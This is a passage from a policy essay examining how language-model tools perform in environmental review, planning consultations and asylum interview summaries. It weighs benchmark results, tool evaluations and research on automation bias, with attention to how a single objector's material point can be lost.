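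Meyur, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Environmental Review and Permitting*, built NEPAQuAD, the first dedicated test of how well models answer questions about environmental impact statements. NEPA experts chose nine statements from different agencies, the longest nearly 900 pages, and picked ten important passages from each. OpenAI's GPT-4 then wrote questions about each passage, with answers and supporting text. The team started with 2,520 questions, discarded those in the wrong format, checked the rest by hand and kept 1,590.

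Of these questions, 789 have a yes-or-no answer. One asks whether a passage on the local economy around an Alaskan army base defines "resource" to include biological studies (it doesn't). The others fall into nine types, such as comparing two things, recalling a detail, describing a process or inferring a consequence. Only 11 ask the model to solve a problem, such as listing the aquatic species likely to live within 50 miles of a project, which is closer to a reviewer's real work.

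The researchers tested five models on the questions in four ways. In the first, the model got only the question. In the second, it also got the full text of the impact statement. In the third, it got the question and the three short chunks of text from the documents that retrieval software had matched most closely to it. In the fourth, it got the question and the exact passage from which GPT-4 had written the question, which the researchers call the gold passage.

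A yes-or-no answer scored either 100% or nothing. For the open questions, GPT-4 compared the facts in each answer with the answer key, which made up three-quarters of the score, and a second program measured how close the two were in meaning. The average scores were:

| Model | Question only | Whole document | Retrieved chunks | Exact passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67.0% | 63.7% | 74.4% | 76.6% |
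| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 64.5% | 66.5% | 75.2% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.8% | 65.9% | 75.5% | 81.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 65.0% | 61.8% | 72.9% | 75.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 66.4% | 59.5% | 74.0% | 72.7% |

Four of the five models did best with the exact passage. Llama 3.1 did slightly better with the retrieved chunks, although the paper's abstract reports that all the models did best with the passage. GPT-4, Mistral and Llama scored lower with the whole document than with no document. This may be partly because the longest statements were too long for GPT-4 and Claude, so the researchers shortened them and may sometimes have removed the answer.

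The scores are less impressive than they look because about half the questions have only two possible answers. A model that guessed those at random and got everything else wrong would still score about 25%. NEPA experts checked the answer key for a random sample of 100 questions and judged 93% of the answers correct, so even a perfect model might not reach 100%. GPT-4 wrote the questions and also marked the answers, including its own, and the team ran each test only once.

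All five models are now several generations old, so these percentages are not a reliable guide to what a model can do in late 2026. But giving the model the exact passage still matters for anyone who relies on such a tool. A reviewer who asks whether the mine would affect any springs will get a good answer only if the software finds the right page. If the only account of the spring is in the rancher's letter, and the tool searches only the company's studies, a better model will not help her.

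### Tests of drafting on newer models

The same laboratory then worked with OpenAI on a harder test, which it presented at a conference in May 2026. *DraftNEPABench*, by Acharya, Lakha and colleagues, tested how well models write sections of impact statements. Nineteen experts who had drafted such statements prepared 102 tasks from published ones. Each task had a description of the section, a list of source documents, detailed instructions on what to include, and a marking scheme. One task was to write five paragraphs on land use and scenery at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, including what the public can see of the site at night.

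The researchers compared two ways of working. In the simpler one, software retrieved relevant passages and the model wrote the section from them. In the other, the model ran as a coding agent, a tool built for programmers that can plan a task, open files, search them and revise its own work. Three models then marked every draft from 1 to 5, where 3 means partially correct, with some omissions or unclear points. The averages were:

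| System | Accuracy | Clarity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with retrieval | 1.90 | 4.11 | 2.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with retrieval | 1.68 | 4.10 | 2.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with retrieval | 1.72 | 4.02 | 2.22 |
| Codex CLI (agent using GPT-5) | 2.92 | 4.20 | 3.27 |
| Gemini CLI (agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 2.62 | 3.90 | 2.90 |
| Claude Code (agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 3.47 | 4.54 | 3.75 |

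The systems varied widely in accuracy but hardly at all in clarity. The least accurate, which scored 1.68 for accuracy, wrote about as clearly as agents that were far more accurate. Reviewers can therefore infer very little about whether a draft's facts are right from how well it is written.

Human experts also scored drafts for 25 of the tasks, giving Claude Code 4.10, Gemini CLI 3.43 and Codex CLI 3.19. They saw only the draft that the model judges had rated highest out of several attempts at each task, so these scores somewhat overstate the agents' usual performance. The experts found some of Claude Code's sections at least as good as the published ones. Some of Codex CLI's would have taken longer to fix than to write from scratch. Gemini CLI tended to use general NEPA phrases where the section needed facts about the site.

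More capable versions of all these systems have come out since, and they would probably score higher. But the test doesn't measure whether a model can choose sources or decide which facts to include, because an expert who already knew what the finished section contained had done both. OpenAI (2026), describing the project, acknowledges that models may not point out that sources are incomplete, inconsistent or out of date unless told to, and the rancher's problem is that the sources are incomplete.

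The experts thought that agents could save one to five hours on each subsection, or up to about 15% of drafting time. The agents produced a draft in 8 to 14 minutes on average, so most of the remaining work is presumably checking and correcting the draft and adding what it lacks. OpenAI still expects average approval times for federally reviewed projects to fall from months to weeks. Drafting time savings of that size could not achieve this alone, so other stages would have to get shorter too. Public comment is one of the few that an agency can shorten by changing a rule.

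### Sorting what the public wrote

A large project can attract thousands of letters. Experts working by hand read each one, mark the passages that raise a substantive point, and sort them into categories, such as "cultural resources", for specialists to answer. To automate this work, CommentNEPA summarises each letter, extracts the concerns with supporting quotations, assigns each concern to one or more categories, and summarises each category with references back to the letters.

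Raab, Nally and colleagues (2025), in *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines*, tested the tool on 1,616 letters from four federal reviews. Most of the letters were about a plan for solar power on public land in the West. The rest were about permits affecting migratory birds and the licences of a nuclear power plant and a nuclear fuel factory. Experts had already sorted all the letters, so the researchers could compare the tool's results with theirs.

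The experts had also picked 74% of the sentences that CommentNEPA quoted. But it quoted only 23% of the sentences that the experts had picked, ranging from 47% for the fuel factory to 18% for the bird permits, and it missed more in longer letters. When an expert had put a letter in a category, the tool put it there too half the time.

The tool did not necessarily miss three-quarters of the objections, because it looks for the best quotation for each concern, while some experts mark whole paragraphs to be safe. Five marked sentences about the spring might reasonably become one quotation. The researchers list this as a possible explanation, along with models' tendency to overlook passages in long texts, but their data cannot distinguish between the two. Some of the category mismatches may also be harmless, because there are up to 62 categories and some are easy to confuse. But a hydrologist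 who reads only the comments under "water" would miss the rancher's letter if the tool had filed it under "grazing".

The test ran without human correction, and the researchers treat it as a baseline. In normal use, experts would correct the results after each batch of perhaps 100 letters, and the system would adjust its instructions accordingly. The system also records every instruction, input and output, and checks that each quotation appears in the letter, though this check cannot detect passages it should have quoted but didn't. The first step deliberately removes information about the author and the tone of the letter. This does no harm with a form letter, but it would remove the fact that the rancher has watched the spring for thirty summers, which is why her account carries weight.

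### Errors in real reviews

Few model errors have been confirmed in named environmental reviews. The clearest evidence comes from slides shown at a 2026 conference of the National Association of Environmental Professionals, whose members write and review these studies. According to the slides, agencies are already receiving AI-generated reports with fabricated citations, wrong references to regulations and generic text that does not describe the site. The slides include a sample paragraph on wetlands that uses the word "important" four times and does not name any wetland. But the slides do not name any projects, so outsiders cannot check how common the problem is or whether any such report led to an approval.

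In 2025, in a case outside environmental review, PolitiFact examined a federal report on Americans' health that cited articles that did not exist. The citations had the correct format, the names of reputable journals and realistic identification numbers, so a reader had to look for the articles to discover that they were missing.

Generic text may be a greater danger to someone like the rancher than a false citation, because a search can't expose it. A paragraph stating that the mine "may affect local water sources, but mitigation will reduce impacts" could be true of almost any mine. Consultants reused paragraphs from earlier studies long before language models, and a large collection of past reviews makes this easier for both people and software. Well-documented cases of a model copying one site's findings into another site's study are hard to find, as are well-documented cases of fabricated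 citations in these studies.

The small number of confirmed cases is weak evidence that the errors are rare, because agencies do not always write these documents themselves. Acharya and colleagues note that many agencies are adopting procedures for reviewing studies prepared by developers, and expect the practice to grow. An agency may then receive a finished study without knowing what software produced it. The agency also needs enough experts to check the text, and Route Fifty's *How a national lab is using data and AI* (2025) reported that it was unclear how staff cuts and the loosening of regulations would affect the effort to speed up permits.

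### Who reads the draft before it becomes final

Outside readers have traditionally done much of the checking of environmental impact statements. Under the federal rules in force until 2025, an agency had to publish a draft statement and allow at least 45 days for comment. A rancher who saw that the section on water omitted her spring could write to the agency, which had to respond in the final version. A scientist could notice that a cited paper did not exist. Correcting either mistake at that stage took the agency a few hours.

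In 2025 CEQ withdrew those rules and left agencies to set their own procedures. That July, the Department of the Interior issued a rule removing the requirement to take public comment on draft reviews, though officials may still ask for comments. The department's Bureau of Land Management would typically handle a mine like the one above the ranch. Opponents are challenging the rule in court.

Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation, also objected in writing to the rule's treatment of categorical exclusions. It argued that the department must document its use of exclusions and may not combine several of them to exempt a project that no single one covers. These points matter more if software does the screening. If a tool wrongly places a project under an exclusion and the agency keeps no written explanation, the public may have no document that reveals the mistake.

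The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took a similar step in August 2026, proposing to stop requiring public notice and comment on some air permits that states issue. States could still notify people under their own laws, but where no law required it, someone living beside a factory might not hear of a permit until the state had granted it. In an Earthjustice article, *How Your Right to Know about Polluting Projects is Under Attack*, Rushing (2026) contends that Americans' say over local projects is "being quietly whittled away".

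Supporters of these changes have arguments besides speed. Since 2023, NEPA has required an agency to ask for public comment when it announces that it will prepare an impact statement, but the Act sets no comment period for the draft. It also generally gives the agency two years to finish, and a second round of comments takes months of that time. Early comments can also be more useful because officials have not yet committed to a plan, which is the reasoning behind the first Gunning principle.

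The second Gunning principle, that people need enough information to respond intelligently, favors consulting people on a draft. When an agency announces a study, it has not yet written the text, so nobody can report a false citation or a missing spring. The rancher could still mention her spring then, if she heard about the project in time and guessed that the company's surveyors would miss it. Many people respond only when they read a draft and find something wrong with it. Raab and colleagues cite research that found a statistically significant effect of public participation on federal environmental decisions.

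Models and shorter comment periods therefore make each other riskier. If an agency publishes a draft, it can use a model whose errors it doesn't fully understand, because people who know the area and have their own reasons to check will find some of the mistakes. Without a published draft, the agency's own reviewers have to find them all. If they miss the spring, the rancher may first learn of the omission from the final statement, when her remaining option is a lawsuit. Courts commonly hear claims that an agency failed to consider relevant information or comments, but the record won't include information she never had a reason to send.

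## What happens to an objection when a model summarises it?

A house extension like the one beside the neighbour's kitchen may draw three letters, which an officer can read in ten minutes. Councils and ministries want summarising tools mainly for proposals that draw many more. Suppose instead that an estate of 300 homes is proposed for the land beside the woman's house. One of the new walls would stand 2.1 metres from her window, and her objection is one of 1,000 submissions.

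Software typically summarises submissions in five steps. It splits each submission into passages, because one letter may cover traffic, drainage and light. It extracts the point each passage makes, groups similar points into themes, and counts how many submissions mention each theme. Finally, it writes the summary, usually a paragraph or so per theme. The sequence varies between products. Consult, which the government's Incubator for AI built for national consultations, first judges whether each response agrees with the proposal. It then generates topics and assigns the responses to them, according to DSIT's *Consult*, the science department's official record of the tool.

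The woman's point can be lost at any of these steps. Splitting may separate "it is 2.1 metres from the glass" from the sentence about the kitchen, so that it is no longer clear what was measured. If the software reads only text, the photograph is lost too. Extraction may keep only "concern about light", as PlanAssist might with a single letter. Grouping may then merge her comment with those of 140 people who think the estate will overshadow the park. A reader of the list of themes will see 141 comments about light, with no sign that one of them contains a measurement. The final text might say, correctly, that many residents were concerned about loss of light, but an officer could not draw the 45-degree line from that.

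The points that survive in a summary depend on the method used. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes research by Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle at Cambridge, who used models to read 63 United Nations texts in four different ways. They found no technical criterion for choosing between the methods, so officials have to make that choice and answer for it.

### Three lost points in a thousand letters

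Suppose the 1,000 submissions make 2,500 points in total. Most of these repeat a few dozen common complaints, but 30 are each made by only one person. If the summary keeps every common complaint and 90% of those 30 points, it will lose three of them on average.

The woman's point has a one in ten chance of being lost, but the council is much more likely to lose at least one of the 30 lone points. If each has a separate 10% chance of disappearing, the chance that all 30 survive is 0.9^30, or about 4%. Even if each had only a 1% chance of disappearing, at least one would be lost about a quarter of the time. A test of overall accuracy would barely show the loss, because a summary that drops three points out of 2,500 still keeps 99.9% of them.

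Many points raised in only one letter do not matter, such as a complaint about the developer's manners. But the legal test is whether a point is material, and a single letter can raise a material consideration that nobody else knows about. If 400 letters predict that house prices will fall, a count of themes will put house prices near the top, although the officer should generally give them no weight. A material point made in one letter will be near the bottom or missing. American agencies have the same problem, since one rancher's comment about a spring can be significant while a thousand copies of a form letter add nothing to the first.

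Repetition in objections is sometimes evidence. If forty households in one street report that their gardens flood, the officer has better grounds to believe it than if only one does. But a count of the reports omits the useful details of which gardens flooded and when.

### PlanAI and the 320 submissions

It is harder to establish how often real tools lose a point that only one person raised. In English planning, the obvious tool to examine is PlanAI, which researchers at the University of Liverpool developed with Greater Cambridge Shared Planning, the joint planning service of two councils. It summarises responses to draft local plans and planning guidance, not objections to individual applications. Those policies matter to objectors later because they contain the tests that officers apply.

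PlanAI identifies which parts of each submission concern which policy, then summarises all the comments by chapter, policy or site. The Liverpool team trained its model on 15 years of Cambridge's consultation responses, according to MHCLG's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026).

The first trial covered three consultations, on the Cambridge Biomedical Campus, developers' obligations and health impact assessments, which together drew 320 submissions. Planners took more than 60 hours to log and summarise them, including about 18.5 hours writing the summaries. PlanAI summarised every submission and wrote an overview report in 16 minutes. Cambridge City Council's *Harnessing the power of AI to transform planning consultations* reports that the project team found "no noticeable differences" in quality between the model's summaries and the planners'.

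That finding comes from the people who built and commissioned the tool. The council's account includes no count of missing points and no description of how the team compared the summaries. A fluent summary that omits a measurement can look as good as one that includes it, unless the reader checks them against the letter.

Five more authorities then tried PlanAI: Greenwich, Hull, Milton Keynes, Tameside and the Liverpool City Region. MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports an efficiency gain of around 90% across them. This is lower than in the first trial, which cut the time from 18.5 hours to 16 minutes, a saving of almost 99%.

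The councils also reported problems. In Greenwich, which had 3,000 comments from 600 respondents, the tool attached some comments to the wrong policy, and overlapping policies made this worse. Some theme reports did not at first distinguish issues raised by many people from those raised by few, so the team had to adjust the settings. MHCLG advises councils to treat the output as a very good first draft and to plan time for checking it.

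Some authorities also needed two to three weeks to redact responses, format the data and run the tool repeatedly until they could use the results. The 90% figure excludes this work. If much of it was staff time, the tool would have taken more effort than it saved on a consultation as small as Cambridge's first three, at least the first time. It would save effort on consultations with thousands of comments, or once a council had its data in order.

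Greater Cambridge let people opt out of the AI summary in its latest local plan consultation. About 5% did, and planners analysed their responses by hand.

Professor Alex Lord, who led the Liverpool work, said that planners would still read each submission when responding to it and making decisions. If they do, an omission from the summary does little harm, because someone with authority will see the original. But PlanAI makes that promise harder to keep, because it separates reading from summarising. A planner who took 18.5 hours to summarise 320 submissions spent about three and a half minutes on each, and had to read the letter to write the summary. Greenwich had three months to process its 3,000 comments and prepare a revised plan, and a team with that deadline has a strong reason to neglect the separate reading.

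### What the Consult tests measured

The national government has published much more detailed tests. It runs about 600 consultations a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses. Its Consult tool finds common themes in all the responses to a question, officials edit and approve the list of themes, and a language model assigns each response to the themes on it.

In the tests, officials saw each response with Consult's themes already ticked, and changed any they thought were wrong. Evaluators then calculated an F1 score for each response, which combines the share of the official's themes that Consult had ticked with the share of Consult's ticks that the official accepted. A perfect match scores 1. If the official chose themes A, B and C, and Consult had ticked only A and B, the score is 0.8.

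| Consultation | Consult against people | People against each other |
|---|---|---|
| Scottish Government, cosmetic procedures | 60% identical, F1 of 0.76 | 62% identical, F1 of 0.81 (from an earlier test) |
| Department for Work and Pensions, disability benefits | 73% identical, F1 of 0.82 | 65% identical, F1 of 0.71 |
| Independent review of the water sector | 83% agreement with at least one of two groups | 55% agreement between the groups |

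The Scottish figures come from Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*. The benefits figures, which cover 87,738 responses and 125 reviewers, come from Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025). The water figures come from Government Technology's *AI tool helping to save taxpayers' money*, which also reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for around £240.

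Consult appears to do better than people in two of the three rows, but the comparisons favour it. In the water exercise, it could agree with either of two groups, while each group could agree only with the other. In the benefits test, both reviewers started from the same ticked boxes. Two people who separately edit the same draft usually end up further from each other than from the draft, so the reviewers would probably match each other less (65%) than they matched the draft (73%) even if the draft were mediocre. Officials also revised the list of themes between the two phases, which may have made the second phase easier.

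The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, developed a similar tool, which has analysed 200,000 responses. They also measured how results change when people see the tool's output first. *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (Department for Transport, 2025) reports that the tool found about 75% of the themes that analysts had identified without seeing its output. In live use, officials reviewed the tool's list of themes before settling the final one, and the tool had found 90% of the themes on that final list. Its F1 score for assigning responses to themes was 0.75 in the first setting and 0.93 in the second. The two settings used different consultations, so seeing the tool's output may not explain the whole difference. But a score from a test in which people corrected the tool's own work is likely to be too high.

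For an objector, the reviewers' corrections are more informative than the scores. In the benefits test, reviewers added 19,047 themes to responses and removed 6,498, or about three omissions for every wrongly assigned theme. In the Scottish test, they added 1,671 and removed 763. The Incubator attributes this to reviewers being more inclined than Consult to include themes.

In the Scottish test, Consult and the reviewers could label a response "Other" if it gave a relevant reason that was missing from the list of themes, or "No Reason Given". Consult used "Other" 47 times, compared with 793 times for the reviewers. In a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given", meaning they had found a reason where Consult had recorded none.

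Not all 793 were lost points, because reviewers sometimes chose "Other" for responses that were just negative, or forgot that a suitable theme existed. They later judged that most of the missing themes had been on Consult's original long list. So the model had found many of these points, and they disappeared when Consult condensed the list and officials edited it. Condensing also merges themes. One draft theme covered all the characteristics that equality law protects, such as age and disability, until the Scottish officials split it up because they needed to know about each one.

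In the benefits test, reviewers marked 4.5% of responses "None of the above". The Incubator regards this as reassuring, and it is good evidence that the list of themes had no large gaps. But 4.5% of the 70,738 responses in that phase is about 3,200 responses that made a substantive point no theme covered, and a material fact raised in only one response would be among them.

The evaluators were most interested in whether Consult's errors changed the ranking of themes. Themes moved by half a place on average in the benefits test, which left out every theme that covered fewer than 5% of the responses to its question. The evaluators reasoned that rare themes have little effect on the overall interpretation. That is sensible for a minister who wants to know what claimants dislike about a reform. But the same rule, applied to the 1,000 letters about the estate, would leave out any point made by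 fewer than 50 people.

The Department for Transport's tool searches for rare themes, which its developers call "golden insights", and lists them beside the main ones. This is the right idea for planning. But the people who then review the themes aim for about 95% confidence that no main theme is missing, and have no such target for rare ones.

### Do models neglect unusual views?

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 language models summarised Americans' written opinions on public questions. For each of two questions, on tariffs and on how AI is changing people's lives, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions and had the models summarise them all together. A smaller model, trained on 3,600 human judgements of summaries, then scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion.

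*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports that summaries represented minority opinions less well than others. This was true both of people who said their view differed from that of most Americans and of opinions that software found to be far from everyone else's in content, such as the view that tariffs help because they restart conversations about race. For people who said they were in the minority, the gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For opinions identified by software, it averaged 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI.

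These gaps are modest but probably real, since they shrank to 0.001 or 0.002 when the researchers picked opinions at random instead of minority ones. A gap of 0.04 is a difference in average scores, so it does not mean that models dropped 4% of minority opinions. The scoring model agreed only moderately with human judges, with a correlation of about 0.48. Newer systems have since replaced the ones tested and may do better.

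Fewer than one in ten of the minority opinions met both definitions. Most people with a rare argument did not know it was rare. The woman with the window may assume the council already has drawings of her house, and so mention the measurement once, in the middle of a paragraph about traffic. The summaries' scores for representativeness also stopped improving once a model had about 100 opinions to work from.

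Part of the gap arises because a summary of 1,000 letters is meant to show what most people thought, so it shouldn't give equal space to every point. An officer needs that summary, but also needs a list of every material fact, which matters more in law. A tool that produces only the summary leaves out that list.

### The asylum summaries

The government summarising tool with the most published checks on individual summaries is the one the Home Office, the interior ministry, uses on asylum interviews. The stakes are far higher than in planning, the law is different, and the tool works on a transcript of questions and answers. But it condenses one person's account, in which a single detail may decide the case. In that respect, its task is closer to summarising the neighbour's letter than to sorting 50,000 responses into themes.

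The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that specialists checked every summary in the pilot before a caseworker saw it, and removed 9% for being inaccurate or missing information. Caseworkers with a summary reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average. To keep the pilot simple, the designers left out where in the transcript each fact came from, and some caseworkers said this limited the time they saved. Of the 26 caseworkers who answered a survey, 23% were not fully confident in the summaries.

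The Home Office sampled the resulting decisions and found no sign that the tool had made them better or worse. But caseworkers in the pilot never used the 9% of summaries that specialists had rejected, so the finding applies only when people check every summary before caseworkers use it. The Home Office ended that check when it gave the tool to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026.

Open Rights Group, which campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, spent six months obtaining information about the Home Office's asylum summary tool through members of Parliament and freedom of information requests. Its report *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, concludes that error rates have been higher since the rollout than in the pilot. Home Office experts checked 203 summaries between April and July, and 22% failed. They reviewed 56 summaries a second time, and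 30 of those failed, or 15% of the original 203. The 203 were about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. The Home Office has no plans for an independent audit.

A random 0.3% sample measures an error rate more precisely than its small share suggests, because precision depends on the number of items checked and hardly at all on their share of the total. If the Home Office chose its 203 summaries at random, the first-stage failure rate for all the summaries is probably between 17% and 28%. The small share matters because checking so few summaries protects almost nobody. If the 15% rate held across 70,000 cases, about 10,000 summaries would have been unfit for use, and the experts would have caught 30 of them.

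The comparison with the pilot's 9% is weaker because the two checks applied different tests. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the Home Office's description of the newer check. A summary fails if the experts do not find it useful for getting to know the case, or if they score its factual consistency at 2 or below. They also score its relevance, which includes whether it left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score alone cannot make a summary fail. The pilot's 9% explicitly included summaries with missing information, so the later rates may understate omissions, the error that a caseworker is least able to notice.

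Ministers give the same assurance as the planners in Cambridge. In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, the government states that caseworkers must read all the evidence specific to a claimant before deciding. Illingworth points out that the 23 minutes the tool saves would otherwise be spent reading the transcript. Caseworkers who already know the outline of a case may read faster, which would be a real gain, or they may skim the parts the summary did not mention. The pilot did not measure which happened.

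The Home Office runs the tool on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. A current model would probably make fewer errors, but an objector to a planning application cannot assume that the council uses one. Public bodies keep software for years, and GPT-4o was already two years old when the Home Office extended the tool to all its asylum staff.

### People leave things out too

Defenders of these tools reply, with good reason, that tired officers also omit points. The Consult tests partly support this. Pairs of officials who looked at the same responses chose identical themes only 55% to 65% of the time, and some of the Scottish reviewers admitted forgetting themes that were on the list. Analysts also sometimes read only a sample of the responses to large consultations, and the Department for Transport's guidance advises them to build their list of themes from a sample of 100 to 200.

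In the estate example, a sample of 200 letters would contain about six of the 30 lone points. Officials sorting the other 800 letters might notice the rest, but they would be looking for themes already on the list. A model can at least read all 1,000 letters.

The tests do not measure how often a planning officer, working under normal pressure, leaves a material fact out of a report. Disagreement between officials over themes does not measure this either, because two officials who choose different themes may both have understood the letter. So nobody can say whether a summary that kept 90% of lone points would be better or worse than current practice, though it could easily be better in a badly understaffed council.

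Human and machine omissions also differ in their pattern. One officer overlooks attachments, while another reads them but is careless about drainage, and colleagues or councillors who know the area catch some of the gaps. If many councils used the same tool, it could repeat the same kind of omission in all of them, and the experiment on minority opinions suggests that models tend to leave out similar things. But a shared fault is easier to find and correct than three hundred separate ones, if someone is looking for it.

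Only the person who wrote a comment can easily spot what its summary leaves out, and Greater Cambridge has tried letting them check. When people comment on its local plan online, a tool instantly shows them a summary, which they can amend before it goes to the council. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* argues for this kind of safeguard, in which people can contest how a system condenses their words. The woman with the window would see "concerned about loss of light" and could add the 2.1 metres. Her correction would protect the summary of her own letter, but it would not stop the next step from merging that summary with the 140 others about light.

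## Do officers still judge for themselves when a draft is in front of them?

Suppose the summary of the neighbour's letter leaves out the kitchen window, and the draft report recommends approving the extension. The officer can still open her letter, visit the house and refuse the application. Ministers rely on that freedom when they say that a person still decides. Experiments on how people work with machine advice give some idea of how often an officer would exercise that freedom.

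Automation bias can lead an officer to follow wrong advice, which psychologists call an error of commission. For example, an officer might sign off a draft that says an extension passes the 45-degree test, even though the officer's own site notes show that it fails. The bias can also lead an officer to miss something the tool did not flag, which is called an error of omission. If the draft never mentions a kitchen window, for instance, the officer might not look for one.

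Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in the 1990s, in research on pilots. Much of the later work builds on a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. The review links automation bias to complacency, which means monitoring a usually reliable machine too little, and explains both by attention. People check an automated task least when other work competes for their attention, as it does for an officer with dozens of open files. The bias affected experts as well as beginners, and neither training nor instructions prevented it.

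### Why people go along with a draft

Part of the explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. An officer's report has to say how much weight each harm deserves. Starting from a blank page, an officer might give the neighbour's loss of light significant weight. If the draft gives it "limited weight", the same officer may change that to "moderate" and sincerely believe they have used their own judgement. Counting how often officers edit drafts is therefore a limited measure of independent judgement, because a draft can still have influenced the officer's conclusion even if it was edited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study in which writing with a chatbot moved both the text and the writers' own views towards the chatbot's suggestions.

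The evidence that time pressure causes automation bias is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, concludes from earlier work that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task. Fluent writing is another plausible cause, because a draft that sets out the policy, the facts and a conclusion in good order looks like careful work. In the tests on environmental impact statements, even the least accurate systems wrote clearly. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no study that directly tested whether fluency makes automation bias worse.

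There is better evidence that extra effort discourages people from disagreeing with AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took more work, and also when they already thought well of AI.

A planning officer who disagrees with a draft approval must rewrite the reasons, may need to ask the applicants for new drawings, and may miss the eight-week deadline. If the officer refuses permission, the applicants can appeal, and an inspector will then go through those reasons line by line. Neighbours cannot appeal an approval. An officer who doubts a draft refusal faces much less work and scrutiny, since approving ends the matter for the applicants. If effort and exposure affect officers as they affect other people, officers will correct drafts that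 are too harsh on applicants more often than drafts that are too harsh on objectors.

### What experiments on officials have found

The best-known experiments on public decisions found less automation bias than this would suggest. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported three studies from the Netherlands in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). In the first, 605 people saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher, and were told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Those told that it came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it.

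The second study, with 904 people, repeated that result and varied the teacher's ethnic background. People were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The authors call this selective adherence, meaning that people take advice when it matches what they already believe about a group. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference.

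In the third study, 1,345 civil servants took part in a similar experiment. They showed no general automation bias either, and no selective adherence. Dutch newspapers had recently given heavy coverage to a scandal in which the tax authority, relying partly on an algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents, many of them from ethnic minorities, of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that this had made officials more alert to discrimination. They may be right, but the evidence for selective adherence comes from members of the public rather than officials, and nobody knows how long the officials' caution lasted.

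These studies test for automation bias by measuring whether people defer to a machine more than to a human expert. An officer who would sign any competent-looking draft, whoever wrote it, would show no bias on this test. Planning objectors need officers who check the draft, and these studies don't measure whether officers do.

In *‘Just like I thought’*, a 2023 experiment, Dutch police officers used a realistic mock system that recommended where to send police. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their own professional intuition. The researchers saw some promise in this, since officers who use their own judgement may reject faulty advice. But such officers catch the tool's mistakes only where their instincts differ from it. A planning officer who already thinks that people who object to extensions are mostly making a fuss will not see a mistake in a draft that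 calls a neighbour's concern minor.

Some groups resist wrong AI advice better than others. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. The estimated chance of following a wrong AI recommendation was 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public.

Many experiments may exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the task. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks close to their real jobs. An officer who signs a report, and may later meet the neighbours it affects, has more reason to check it than those workers did.

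### Reviewing what a language model wrote

Published trials of how language-model drafts affect planning officers are hard to find. The nearest substitute is a trial with experienced caseworkers, who also apply complicated public rules to individual cases. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles that help people apply for food stamps and other benefits. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about eligibility. Thirty-one caseworkers had no help, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers chose the suggestions in advance, mixing right and wrong ones to set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

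Overall, caseworkers did better with the chatbot, answering 70% of questions correctly on average, compared with 49% without it. To isolate the harm from wrong suggestions, the researchers then looked at 35 questions on which some caseworkers had seen one. These questions were harder than average.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38% right | 73% right | 19% right |
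| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% |

On the easy questions, a correct suggestion raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by about 45. A chatbot would therefore have to be right more than four times in five to help on those questions, but only about one time in six on the hard ones. This is a problem for PlanAssist, which starts with householder applications because officers find most of them straightforward, and a tool can do more harm than good on work that people already do well.

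The exact thresholds may not be reliable. There were only four easy questions, and the researchers classed them as easy because the unaided group did well on them, which probably inflates that group's score a little. Answering multiple-choice questions is also very different from writing an officer's report. But the pattern holds at all three levels of difficulty, and the participants had four years' experience on average.

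The caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between how accurate they thought it was and how accurate it really was came to 0.04. They said they followed it about 70% of the time, and their agreement did not vary significantly with its quality. They also rejected good advice, getting only 65% of the hard questions right even when the chatbot was always right. An officer who judged drafts this way would sometimes reject a sound paragraph and keep a faulty one.

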